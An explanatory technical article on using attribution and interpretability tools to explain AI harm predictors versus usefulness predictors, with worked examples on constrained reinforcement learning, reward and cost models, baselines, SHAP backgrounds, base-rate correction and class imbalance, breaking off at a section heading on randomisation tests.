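# Explaining why an AI system judged an action dangerous and why it judged it useful

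## Harm predictors, usefulness predictors and the tools that explain them

Before acting, many AI systems estimate how much harm an action may do and how useful it will be. For example, a delivery robot may have to carry a parcel across a town centre, either along a busy pavement or through an empty service lane that takes twice as long. One part of its software estimates how useful each route is for the delivery, and another estimates the danger of hitting somebody. If the robot takes the lane, its owner may want to know why the software rated the pavement as dangerous and also why it rated the pavement as useful. The two questions may have quite different answers.

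The *harm predictor* is the part of a system that estimates how dangerous an action, a request or an answer is, and the *usefulness predictor* is the part that estimates reward, task value or helpfulness. Explainable AI, the field that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs, has produced many tools, and most of them can be used to explain either estimate. It is much less clear whether they work equally well on both, because few researchers have run the same tool on both estimates, and the existing comparisons are small.

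### The constrained decision problem

Engineers often train a robot like this one by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error on a numerical signal. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. The constrained version, which the literature usually traces to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a second signal, a cost $c_t$, and a limit on it. For the robot the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

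$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected sum of rewards over time, $J_C$ is the expected sum of costs, and $d$ is the safety budget. Both sums discount the future: a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes each later step count for less.

A *critic* is a network that estimates such a sum from a given situation onwards. In the notation of *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents under constraints, the two critics for a state $s$ and an action $a$ are

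$$Q_R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big], \qquad Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big].$$

The reward critic $Q_R$ is the robot's usefulness predictor, and the risk critic $Q_C$, which many papers call a cost critic, is its harm predictor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) similarly describes the two as "usefulness" and "violation risk". Their formulas are the same except that one uses the signal $r$ and the other uses $c$. If the two critics need different explanations, the reason must therefore lie in these signals, in the data, or in the networks that learn from them.

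To trade one sum against the other, most methods use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward. During training, the algorithm raises it when the policy's cost exceeds the safety limit and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. Suppose the robot's critics estimate a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.05 for the pavement, and a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.01 for the lane. With a multiplier of 50, the robot chooses the pavement, which scores 7.5 (10 − 50 × 0.05) against 5.5 for the lane. With a multiplier of 200, it chooses the lane, which scores 4 against 0, even though the critics' estimates are the same. A complete explanation of the robot's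 choice therefore needs the multiplier's value as well as an account of each critic.

An explanation may need to cover more than the reward and cost critics. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves a mobile network and can take three actions. Each action's net score is its reward score minus four times its cost score. Flying to a crowded spot has the best reward score (5.2 above the average action) but a high cost score (1.4 above), so it nets −0.4. Hovering nets 2.0 and flying to the charger nets 2.7. The controller still hovers and keeps the charger as a fallback, and a separate hard safety check would have blocked the crowded spot whatever the weight on cost. An explanation of the two critics alone would miss both the controller's choice and the safety check.

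If engineers replace the second signal with a large collision penalty in the reward, the agent may still accept a collision when it expects enough reward elsewhere, as Bista points out for a penalty of −100. The penalty also combines danger and usefulness in one number, so there are no longer two separate judgments to explain. Researchers can add separate critics to an agent that lacks them. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) fitted a risk critic and a task critic to the recorded behaviour of navigation agents that were already trained. This method can be used to explain almost any agent, though the agent may never have computed the risk estimate on which the explanation rests.

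### The same pair in language models

Developers of language models get their signals from human raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt. A *reward model* then learns to give higher scores to the answers raters would prefer. In the usual formulation, the chance that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function.

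Raters' preferences often mix helpfulness with harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore collected the two judgments separately. Their raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost model's scale, so scores above zero mean harmful. A Lagrange multiplier then combined the two models, exactly as in the robot's case. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including one that replaces the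 limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Other developers combine the judgments earlier. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained some reward models on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on both. A model trained on both outputs a single score, so nobody can read a harm estimate off it directly. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 is somewhere in between. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness ($h$) and for safety ($s$), then trained on the product $h \cdot s$, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

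A finished chat model answers or refuses, but it usually has no separate output for harm. Any harm predictor it has must therefore be in its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a *harmfulness direction* in the activations, which separates harmful from harmless requests, and a distinct *refusal direction*, which separates refused requests from answered ones. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal users, likewise describes recognising harm and refusing as processes that "appear to be separable". A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the harm predictor computed.

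### The tools

An *attribution* divides an output among the inputs or internal parts that contributed to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this is hard even in principle because a model may have thousands of input features and only one output, so infinitely many divisions fit. Designers of attribution methods narrow the choice by requiring certain properties, and the resulting attribution depends on which properties they require.

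**Gradients** measure how fast one output of a trained network changes, for a given input, when each input feature changes very slightly. For the robot's risk critic, they form a heatmap over the camera image. The gradient can be near zero even for a feature the network depends on heavily, which researchers call saturation.

**Integrated gradients.** This tool also takes a *baseline*, a reference input such as a blank image or a masked word, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $\hat{x}$ to the real input $x$. Feature $i$ receives

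$$a_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\hat{x} + t(x-\hat{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

and the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$, a property called completeness. They depend on the choice of baseline. They are also linear, which helps with paired predictors. With a shared baseline, the attribution for $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$ is the attribution for the reward critic minus $\lambda$ times the attribution for the risk critic, so the robot's owner can study the two separately and lose nothing. OpenAI's product of scores has no such split. Its gradient is $s\nabla h + h\nabla s$, and when the safety score is zero the first term vanishes. A gradient of the combined reward would then show nothing about helpfulness, even if the helpfulness score itself varied a great deal with the wording of the answer.

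**Occlusion** doesn't require access to the model's internals. The tool masks one piece of the input, such as a pedestrian or a word, runs the model again and reports how much the output changed. But masking creates an unnatural input, so, as Wang and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether the output fell because an important feature was missing or because the masking itself disturbed the model.

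**Attribution to internal components.** The same question applies to neurons, layers and attention heads (the units that move information between words). The tool takes a model and a set of inputs and gives each component a score. Tanwar and Atanasova scored each neuron simply by its average activation on helpfulness or harmlessness data and kept the top tenth. A high average shows only that a neuron is active on that data, so they then ablated the chosen neurons (set them to zero) and measured how much accuracy the reward model lost.

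**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher could run the robot's risk critic on a pavement with people and on the same pavement empty, then copy one layer's activation from the first run into the second. If the risk estimate jumps, that layer carries information about the people. Researchers can also patch between models, as Tanwar and Atanasova did from their single-purpose reward models into the mixed one. Because patching intervenes on the computation, it gives better evidence about causes than a score based on activity does, but only for the inputs and components that the researcher picked.

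**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This gives a short list of active features and their strengths. People then have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

**Self-explanations.** A language model can also explain in words why it did something, when asked a question or told to give reasons. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to add a brief rationale when it refuses, and the helpfulness score rewards refusals that are transparent and well reasoned. But that score depends only on the prompt and the final answer, not on the computation that led to the refusal, so a well-written reason can get full marks even if it isn't why the model refused.

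### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the output, and merely *plausible* if it convinces a reader without doing so. Wang and colleagues cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap centred on the animal's muzzle would have looked right but been unfaithful. A heatmap of the snow would have looked like a mistake, but it would have correctly shown that the classifier was relying on the background instead of the animal.

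Heatmaps probably mislead people more easily about harm predictors than about usefulness predictors. Most people already have a firm idea of what makes a pavement dangerous, so a heatmap that highlights the pedestrians will satisfy them even if the predictor is responding to the stripes of a zebra crossing. Fewer people have such expectations about a reward estimate, so they may look at its heatmap with a more open mind.

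Testing for faithfulness therefore has to involve the model and not just the reader. Shefin and colleagues ran the two kinds of test separately. Their fidelity scores compared the explanations with the agents' actual actions and the critics' actual values. A separate study asked 270 people what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal. Good answers in that study show that people understood something useful, but not that the explanation matched the agent's computation. Another check, the *randomisation test*, scrambles the model's weights or its training labels to see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned.

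### Four differences that exist before any tool runs

The two critics have similar formulas, but the predictors built on them usually differ in practice, often in *base rate*, the share of cases in which the event occurs. The robot earns a reward on nearly every trip but may go thousands of trips without a collision, so the risk critic has far fewer positive examples to learn from. Harm is not always rare, though. When Dai and colleagues tested their starting model, Alpaca-7B, on a set of evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08% of its answers harmful. Many of those prompts came from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. After three rounds of safety training, the figure for the same kind of harm was 2.45%.

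Harm and usefulness predictors can also differ in whether their outputs are binary or graded. In Bista's drone example, every cost is a yes-or-no event, such as a battery below 15% or two drones too close together, while the reward adds up graded quantities such as service quality and energy use. Yuan and colleagues evaluated safety as 0 or 1 and helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and they averaged helpfulness only over the answers that had passed as safe. Safety scores can be graded too. Yuan and colleagues' training score for safety took intermediate values for borderline violations, and a risk critic gives a graded estimate even when each single cost is 0 or 1, because it estimates an expected sum. A threshold may still be applied when the system is used. Shefin and colleagues, for example, let a backup policy take over whenever the risk critic's value passed a fixed limit. Someone explaining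 such a system has to decide whether to explain the graded estimate or the crossing of the limit. A predictor that outputs a probability offers a similar choice, because explaining the probability can give a different picture of the same case than explaining its *logit*, the score before conversion, which equals the logarithm of the odds.

Labels for harm and for usefulness may differ in quality, and either kind can be the worse one. In the data of Dai and colleagues, raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, a small gap. (When raters had to give one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%.) Models trained on data from all three rounds gave mixed results. The reward model ranked pairs correctly 73.95% of the time and the cost model 70.44%, but the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85.83% accuracy. For the robot, harm labels might be the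 better ones, since a bump sensor records collisions reliably while customers' ratings of a delivery vary with their mood. However, the sensor does not record near misses. If a predictor learned from poor labels, its explanation may make little sense because the predictor itself is flawed, even if the explanation tool works correctly.

Finally, the two predictors may share internal parts. Dai and colleagues trained two independent models, but a robot's critics could easily use the same layers to process camera images, and a mixed reward model shares everything up to its single score. Ablating a shared component to study harm will also disturb the usefulness estimate. Even separately trained models can overlap. Tanwar and Atanasova found an overlap of about half between the neurons linked to helpfulness in one model and those linked to harmlessness in another. Two predictors can also share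 most of their parts and still produce unrelated scores. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset with separate ratings for the two qualities, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, but this does not show that the two are computed separately.

Suppose the heatmap for the robot's reward critic is crisp and the one for its risk critic is a scatter of dots. The scatter might come from the small number of collisions, the yes-or-no cost, the unrecorded near misses, or image layers that training tuned mostly for reward, rather than from harm itself. To test this, researchers could give the robot a harmless yes-or-no bonus that is as rare as a collision, train a third critic on it with the same layers and equally reliable labels, and run the same tool. If that heatmap is also a scatter of dots, something other than danger makes the risk critic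 hard to explain.

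## Attributing a verdict to inputs when harm is rare

A heatmap also depends on which output the person running the attribution tool chooses to explain, which baseline they measure from, what they compare the case with, and how they allow for the rarity of harm. Explaining a usefulness predictor involves the same choices, but they often matter less because a reward estimate is seldom the probability of a rare event.

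A simplified delivery robot with two inputs makes the choices easy to follow. Let $a$ be 1 if the robot drives at full speed and 0 if it drives at walking pace. Let $b$ be 1 if it takes the busy pavement and 0 if it takes the empty lane. The harm predictor computes a logit $z$ and turns it into a collision probability $p$, while the usefulness predictor computes a reward $r$:

$$z = -6 + 5a + 5b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad r = 2a + b.$$

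The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At full speed on the pavement, the logit is 4, the collision probability is 0.982 and the reward is 3. With only one of the two inputs switched on, the probability is 0.269, and with neither it is 0.0025. The owner wants to know why the software rated the fast pavement trip so dangerous.

### Probability or logit

Three common tools give three different answers when the owner asks about the probability, and one answer when the owner asks about the logit.

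| Tool | Harm probability, each input | Harm logit, each input | Reward, speed | Reward, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.088 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0.49 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Removing one input | 0.71 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient of the probability with respect to speed is $5p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.982, that is 5 × 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.088, so speed and pavement would look almost irrelevant on a gradient heatmap. This happens because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, which is called saturation. The gradient is right that a very small change in either input would barely move the probability, but the owner asked why the probability is high, which is a question about a large change.

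Saturation also distorts comparisons between trips. At full speed in the lane, where the probability is only 0.269, each gradient is 0.98, eleven times as large as on the far more dangerous pavement trip. On a slow trip in the lane, each gradient is 0.012. When harm is rare, most of a predictor's verdicts fall at this low-probability end of the curve, so most of its probability heatmaps will be faint, and the brightest will be for borderline cases.

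Integrated gradients avoid this problem. Along the path from (0,0) to (1,1), the probability rises by 0.98, and the method credits each input with half of that, 0.49. Over three-quarters of the rise happens between 40% and 80% of the way along, where the curve is steep, so a tool that samples the path at only a few points can miss much of the rise. The path also runs through inputs that don't exist, such as a robot that is 60% on the pavement.

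Removing an input gives the largest numbers. Taking away either speed or the pavement lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.269, a fall of 0.71. The two falls add up to 1.43, which is more than the whole probability, because the danger comes mostly from the combination. Removing either input removes most of the danger, so the sum counts the shared part twice. Starting from the slow lane trip and adding one input at a time gives a sum that is too small, since each input alone raises the probability by only 0.27.

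The disagreement disappears on the logit scale because the toy logit is a plain sum. This is a good reason to explain the logit when we want to know what evidence the predictor used and how much weight it gave each piece. But the logit is a poor guide to what the owner should do. The removal figures on the probability scale show that slowing down or switching to the lane would each cut the risk by about three-quarters, which isn't obvious from an attribution of "5 and 5".

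The probability is also the right output to attribute if the robot's decision uses it. Suppose the robot maximises $r - \lambda p$ with a harm weight $\lambda$ of 10. Removing speed lowers reward by 2 points and weighted harm by 7.1 points. The owner can compare these numbers directly because they are in the same units, whereas a logit attribution of 5 has no fixed conversion to reward.

The reward columns are tidy because the reward formula is linear, not because usefulness is easier to explain than harm. If the same reward were passed through a logistic function to give a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, that score would saturate too. At a reward of 3, the gradients would shrink from 2 and 1 to 0.09 and 0.05. Using the logit removes only the saturation from the final step. The hidden layers of a deep network can also saturate, in either predictor.

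### The baseline and the contrast

The baseline (0,0) stands for a slow, quiet trip, so it suits the fast pavement trip but fails for the slow lane trip itself. If the owner asks why the software rated the slow lane trip as safe, the input and the baseline are identical, so the output difference is zero and integrated gradients assign zero to every input. The heatmap is then blank, even if the verdict is sound.

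The reward estimate for the same trip is blank too, so the problem is not limited to harm predictors, though it probably affects them more often. When harm is rare, the verdict is usually "safe", and the usual baselines (a blank image, an empty scene, an average day) tend to be safe too. Reward estimates vary between ordinary trips, so they differ from the baseline more often.

Choosing another baseline fixes the blank heatmap by changing what the attribution explains. Measured from the fast pavement trip, the slow lane trip's harm logit is 10 lower, with each input contributing −5. Its reward is 3 lower, with speed contributing −2 and the pavement −1. The owner now learns why this trip is safe compared with a fast one through the crowd. Philosophers and psychologists call this a contrastive explanation. Every attribution with a baseline is contrastive, even if nobody chose the contrast deliberately.

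The attributions for a dangerous verdict also depend on the comparison. Compared with a slow trip on the same pavement, the fast pavement trip's extra risk is attributed entirely to speed (5 on the logit scale, or 0.71 in probability) and not to the pavement, which is the same in both. Compared with the slow trip in the lane, its extra risk is attributed equally to speed and pavement. Both explanations are correct, but readers can't tell which one a report is giving unless it states the comparison.

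When a classifier has more than two outcomes, it is better to explain the difference between the scores of the two outcomes being compared than to explain one score alone. Suppose the harm predictor scores "collision", "near miss" and "safe", and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If speed adds 7 to the collision score and 2 to the safe score, an attribution for the collision score alone credits speed with 7, although only 5 of that separates collision from safe. With two outcomes, the difference is the logit $z$.

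Many tools use a collection of cases in place of a single baseline. The best known is SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features on in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In the robot's case, speed adds 0.27 to the probability if it comes first and 0.71 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.49. The KernelSHAP version replaces features that are "off" with values from a background dataset, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes. The paper also cites earlier work in which an ordinary decision, such as sorting ages into bands, changed SHAP's ranking of features.

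When harm is rare, SHAP values depend heavily on the mix of trips in the background. For a linear formula, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Suppose 99% of the background trips are slow lane trips and 1% are fast pavement trips. On the harm logit, each input then gets 4.95 for the fast pavement trip and −0.05 for the slow lane trip. If the background is half and half, the figures are 2.5 and −2.5. The balanced background therefore gives safe verdicts much larger attributions and roughly halves those for dangerous ones. It also roughly halves speed's share of the reward for the fast pavement trip, from 1.98 to 1. A harm explanation and a usefulness explanation are therefore comparable only if both use the same background.

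In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) tested such a change on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Their data covered 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died. They explained the network with one background that kept the 8.8% rate and another in which half the patients had died. With the first, they marked 14 points in their plots where a patient's attribution went against the general trend, such as an old patient whose age seemed to lower the risk. Balancing the background reduced these to three, and also balancing the set of patients whose predictions they explained reduced them to one.

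A point that breaks a trend may still describe the network correctly, so tidier plots are weak evidence of faithfulness. As a second check, Liu and colleagues trained new networks on only the top-ranked variables from each version. They scored each network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. The largest gain from the balanced ranking was 0.014, with three variables (from 0.733 to 0.747). With 12 or more variables, there was almost no difference. Liu and colleagues argue that a mostly negative background leads SHAP to overestimate attributions for the rarer class. In the robot example, though, both values are exact. The 4.95 measures how this trip differs from a typical one, and the 2.5 measures how it differs from an even mix of safe and dangerous trips.

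### When masking itself looks safe

Speed is easy to remove from the toy formula because it can be 0. To remove part of an image or a sentence, the tool has to replace it with something unnatural, usually black pixels or a placeholder word. If the replacement shifts the model's output in a particular direction, researchers call the shift *missingness bias*.

When masking inputs distorts a harm predictor's output, the worrying error is a shift towards "safe". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image model correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changes the model's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still clearly visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to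 be.

Suppose the robot's harm predictor has a third input, the colour of the parcel, with a weight of zero, and that masking any input lowers the harm logit by an extra 1. The tool then attributes 6 each to speed and pavement instead of 5, and 1 to parcel colour instead of 0. If masking did not add a similar shift to the reward estimate, the owner would see irrelevant inputs in the explanation of harm but not in the explanation of usefulness. Nobody has yet run this comparison on a paired harm and reward predictor, and masking could shift a reward estimate just as far, up or down.

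One can check for the drift without any explanation at all, by masking inputs at random and counting the verdicts. The measure that Sridhar and colleagues use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class shares on masked inputs, $q_k$, and on clean ones, $c_k$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{c_k}.$$

If a model classifies half of the clean scans as showing tumours but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6, or about 0.19. It is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. When harm is rare, the masked sample should include plenty of inputs that the predictor classifies as harmful. Otherwise, if only 1% of clean inputs get a "harmful" verdict, the bias is just 0.01 even when every masked input gets a "harmless" one.

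Earlier remedies retrained the model on masked inputs, changed its architecture or filled the masked parts with realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear layer on top of its output scores, so that the verdict on a masked input matches the verdict on the original. With two classes, the layer has only six adjustable numbers. They tested it on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, and found that it reduced the bias from masking and often matched or beat the more demanding remedies. The bias grew with the share of the input they masked, so a separate layer for each masking rate worked better than a single layer for all rates.

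On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations also improved. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input.) The test masked all but the highest-ranked patches and checked whether the model stayed confident. But the new layer has learned to keep its verdict the same under masking, so some of the gain may come from the test rather than from a better ranking. The improved explanation also describes the model together with its new layer, which may not be the system that made the original decision.

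### Correcting for the base rate

Engineers who train a harm predictor often collect about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, because a random sample would contain hardly any harm. In a driving dataset built this way, about half of the trips end in a collision, so the predictor's probabilities are far too high for real trips. If the sampling depended only on whether a case was labeled harmful, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for the error.

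Let $\tau$ be the true share of harmful cases and $\bar{y}$ their share in the training sample. In the real world, the odds that a case with inputs $x$ is harmful are

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{harm})}{P(x \mid \text{no harm})} \cdot \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

In the training sample, harmful cases look the same as they do in the world, and so do harmless ones. Only the second factor changes, to $\bar{y}/(1-\bar{y})$. Dividing one expression by the other cancels everything that depends on $x$, and taking logarithms leaves

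$$z_{\text{true}} = z_{\text{sample}} - \ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right].$$

King and Zeng (2001) give this correction in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, written for political scientists who study wars and other rare events. They trace it to 1970s work in epidemiology and econometrics. They say it also holds for a neural network with a logit output, where only the constant in the last layer needs to change.

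If half of the robot's training trips were harmful but the true share is 1%, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from every logit. The logit for the fast pavement trip falls from 4 to −0.6, and the collision probability falls from 0.98 to 0.36. Speed and pavement still get logit attributions of 5 each, because the correction subtracts the same constant from the logits of the input and the baseline.

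The probability attributions change a lot, and in different directions. Integrated gradients fall from 0.49 to 0.18 for each input, and the effect of removing one input falls from 0.71 to 0.35. The gradient rises thirteenfold, from 0.088 to 1.15, because the corrected probability has moved off the flat end of the curve. An engineer who compared gradient heatmaps before and after the correction might think the predictor had become much more sensitive to speed, even though the correction changed only a constant.

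The correction can also change what the robot does. With a harm weight of 10, the uncorrected predictor gives the fast lane trip a score of 2 − 2.69 = −0.69, and the robot prefers the slow lane trip, which scores −0.02. After the correction, the fast lane trip has a collision probability of 0.004 and scores 1.96, the best of the four options. The robot's decision can therefore change while the logit explanation stays exactly the same, so an explanation of the decision has to include the base rate along with the attributions.

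Weighting the training loss has much the same effect as resampling. Liu and colleagues gave each death a weight of 0.92 and each survival a weight of 0.08. In a network that fits its data well, this multiplies the predicted odds of death by 11.5, so the logit is too high by ln 11.5, or 2.4. A reader who took the network's output as a patient's actual risk of dying would badly overestimate that risk.

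All this holds only if the examples were sampled by label alone. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole population. The two groups then differ in whether they sought medical care as well as in whether they have cancer, and subtracting a constant can't correct for that. Datasets for language models can easily have the same flaw. If the harmful requests come from testers who were trying to provoke the model and the harmless ones from ordinary users, the predictor may learn to recognise the testers' style. Subtracting a constant would then correct the average probability at best, and the attributions would still point to the style.

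The formula also assumes that the model has the right form. King and Zeng note that if it doesn't, weighting each case by its class's true share divided by that class's sample share can work better in large samples. For the robot, this means a weight of 0.02 for harmful trips and 1.98 for harmless ones. Weighting refits the whole model, so it can change the logit attributions, unlike correcting the constant.

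Usefulness predictors have no exact counterpart to this correction. A reward model trained on pairs of answers uses only the difference between their scores, so a constant added to every score cancels and there is no base rate to correct. Collecting extra high-reward trips can distort the weights of a predictor that learns a graded reward by ordinary regression. This is worse than the harm predictor's problem because subtracting a constant will not restore the weights.

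### Too few harmful examples

A base rate of 1% and a shortage of harmful examples are different problems, though they usually occur together. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) compares three samples with the same 2% event rate: 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be fine, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty.

King and Zeng reach the same conclusion mathematically. For a simple model with one input whose weight is already known, they estimate the average error in the fitted constant as roughly $(\bar\pi - 0.5)/(n\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi))$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of the event. When the event is rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 5 collisions in the data, the logit is about 0.1 too low on average, whether the robot made a thousand trips or a million. With 200 collisions,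 it is about 0.0025 too low. In models with more inputs, a shortage of events also distorts the weights, and King and Zeng expect larger effects in neural networks. A shortage of examples can therefore distort logit attributions, even though a low base rate alone does not.

Few studies examine how class imbalance affects explanations. Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* that few interpretability techniques have been adapted to imbalanced data. The existing experiments compare a rare class with a common one, or one demographic group with another. None compares a harm predictor with a usefulness predictor, so their results apply here only to the extent that the cause they identify is present in one predictor and missing in the other.

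The clearest effect comes from a simulation by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They generated data with ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. For each class ratio, they trained 30 models and checked whether the models agreed on which of two features in a group was more important overall. With equal classes, 7 of the 20 within-group pairs were unstable. At a ratio of 1:3, 19 were unstable, and from 1:5 to 1:20, all 20 were.

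The flip rate of the worst pair of features, meaning the share of model pairs that disagreed about its order, rose only from 0.480 to 0.517, which is the maximum for 30 models. Disagreement is highest when 15 models rank one feature first and 15 rank the other first, because 225 of the 435 possible pairs of models then disagree. The models were already split almost evenly on the worst pair before the classes became unequal, and the imbalance brought the other pairs to the same state.

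The underlying cause is the correlation between features. Suppose the robot measures both the number of people ahead and the noise level, and the two nearly always rise together. One training run may give people a weight of 5 and noise a weight of 0, another may do the reverse, and both will predict collisions equally well. Caraker and colleagues argue that when one class has few examples, the data rule out fewer of these alternatives. In a companion simulation with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to all 20. This suggests that losing information increases the instability, and that rarity is only one cause of that loss. In a third experiment, correlated features whose true effects differed kept their order in every run, even at a correlation of 0.95.

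For the robot, a risk critic with few collisions to learn from will therefore probably give a less repeatable ranking of correlated inputs than a reward critic that learns from every trip. A usefulness predictor for a rare success should be just as unstable. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. The average is stable, but it describes what the training method tends to produce, while the robot runs a single model that may rely entirely on noise.

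Small changes to the input can also change an explanation, even if the model stays the same. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied this in a network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather variables, using data in which frost occurred in about 1% of cases. They altered each case slightly, kept the altered copies that received the same verdict, and measured how much the explanation's ranking of the variables changed. When they added random noise, the rankings from integrated gradients changed more for frost than for ordinary weather. The difference shrank when they instead moved each case a little towards a similar real one, so much of the apparent instability of the frost explanations came from noise that created unrealistic weather.

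With realistic changes, the average rank correlation for frost cases was 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for layer-wise relevance propagation. (DeepLIFT and relevance propagation both pass the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules.) Relevance propagation sometimes returned zero for every variable, which Vascotto and colleagues put down to vanishing gradients. The choice of tool therefore made a large difference even within the rare class. The network was mediocre on frost, with an F1 score (which combines missed events and false alarms) of 0.51, compared with 1.00 for ordinary weather. A stable explanation of such a network may consistently describe its mistakes, and randomisation tests are needed to show that the explanation depends on anything the network learned.

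Imbalance may matter less than these results suggest. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether simple explanation models imitate a complex one equally well for different sexes and races. It found gaps between the groups, and reported that the gaps stayed about the same when the rarer label was repeated in the training data until the labels were balanced.

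This counter-evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reported figures cover two datasets. In one, on criminal reoffending, the more common label covers only 55% of cases, so there was little imbalance to remove. In the other, 95% of law students pass the bar exam, but the main experiments had already balanced the labels when training the complex model. A separate run without balancing produced mixed results for a neural network. When a decision tree imitated the network, the gap in a ranking-based measure was 21.7 percentage points without balancing and 5.8 with it. When a smoother additive model imitated it, the gap was about 5 points either way. The measure becomes erratic when a model very rarely predicts failure, which may explain part of the 21.7-point gap.

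Measuring fidelity group by group does carry over to harm predictors. If 1% of the robot's trips get a "dangerous" verdict, a simple model that always outputs "safe" will agree with the harm predictor on 99% of trips but explain none of the verdicts the owner is likely to ask about. Reporting agreement separately for dangerous and safe verdicts exposes this failure. A reward estimate has no such split by default, but engineers can divide trips into high and low reward and report agreement for each group.

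## Randomisation tests for each predictor

Randomisation tests can detect tools that produce stable, sensible-looking heatmaps without using anything the predictor learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines every pedestrian and kerb in the robot's camera image, and many people would accept the result as an explanation of danger.

Nobody seems to have run the same randomisation test on both a harm output and a reward output. The closest experiments cover reward estimates alone, or pairs of outputs unrelated to harm, so the conclusions below about paired predictors are partly inference.

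### Scrambling weights and labels

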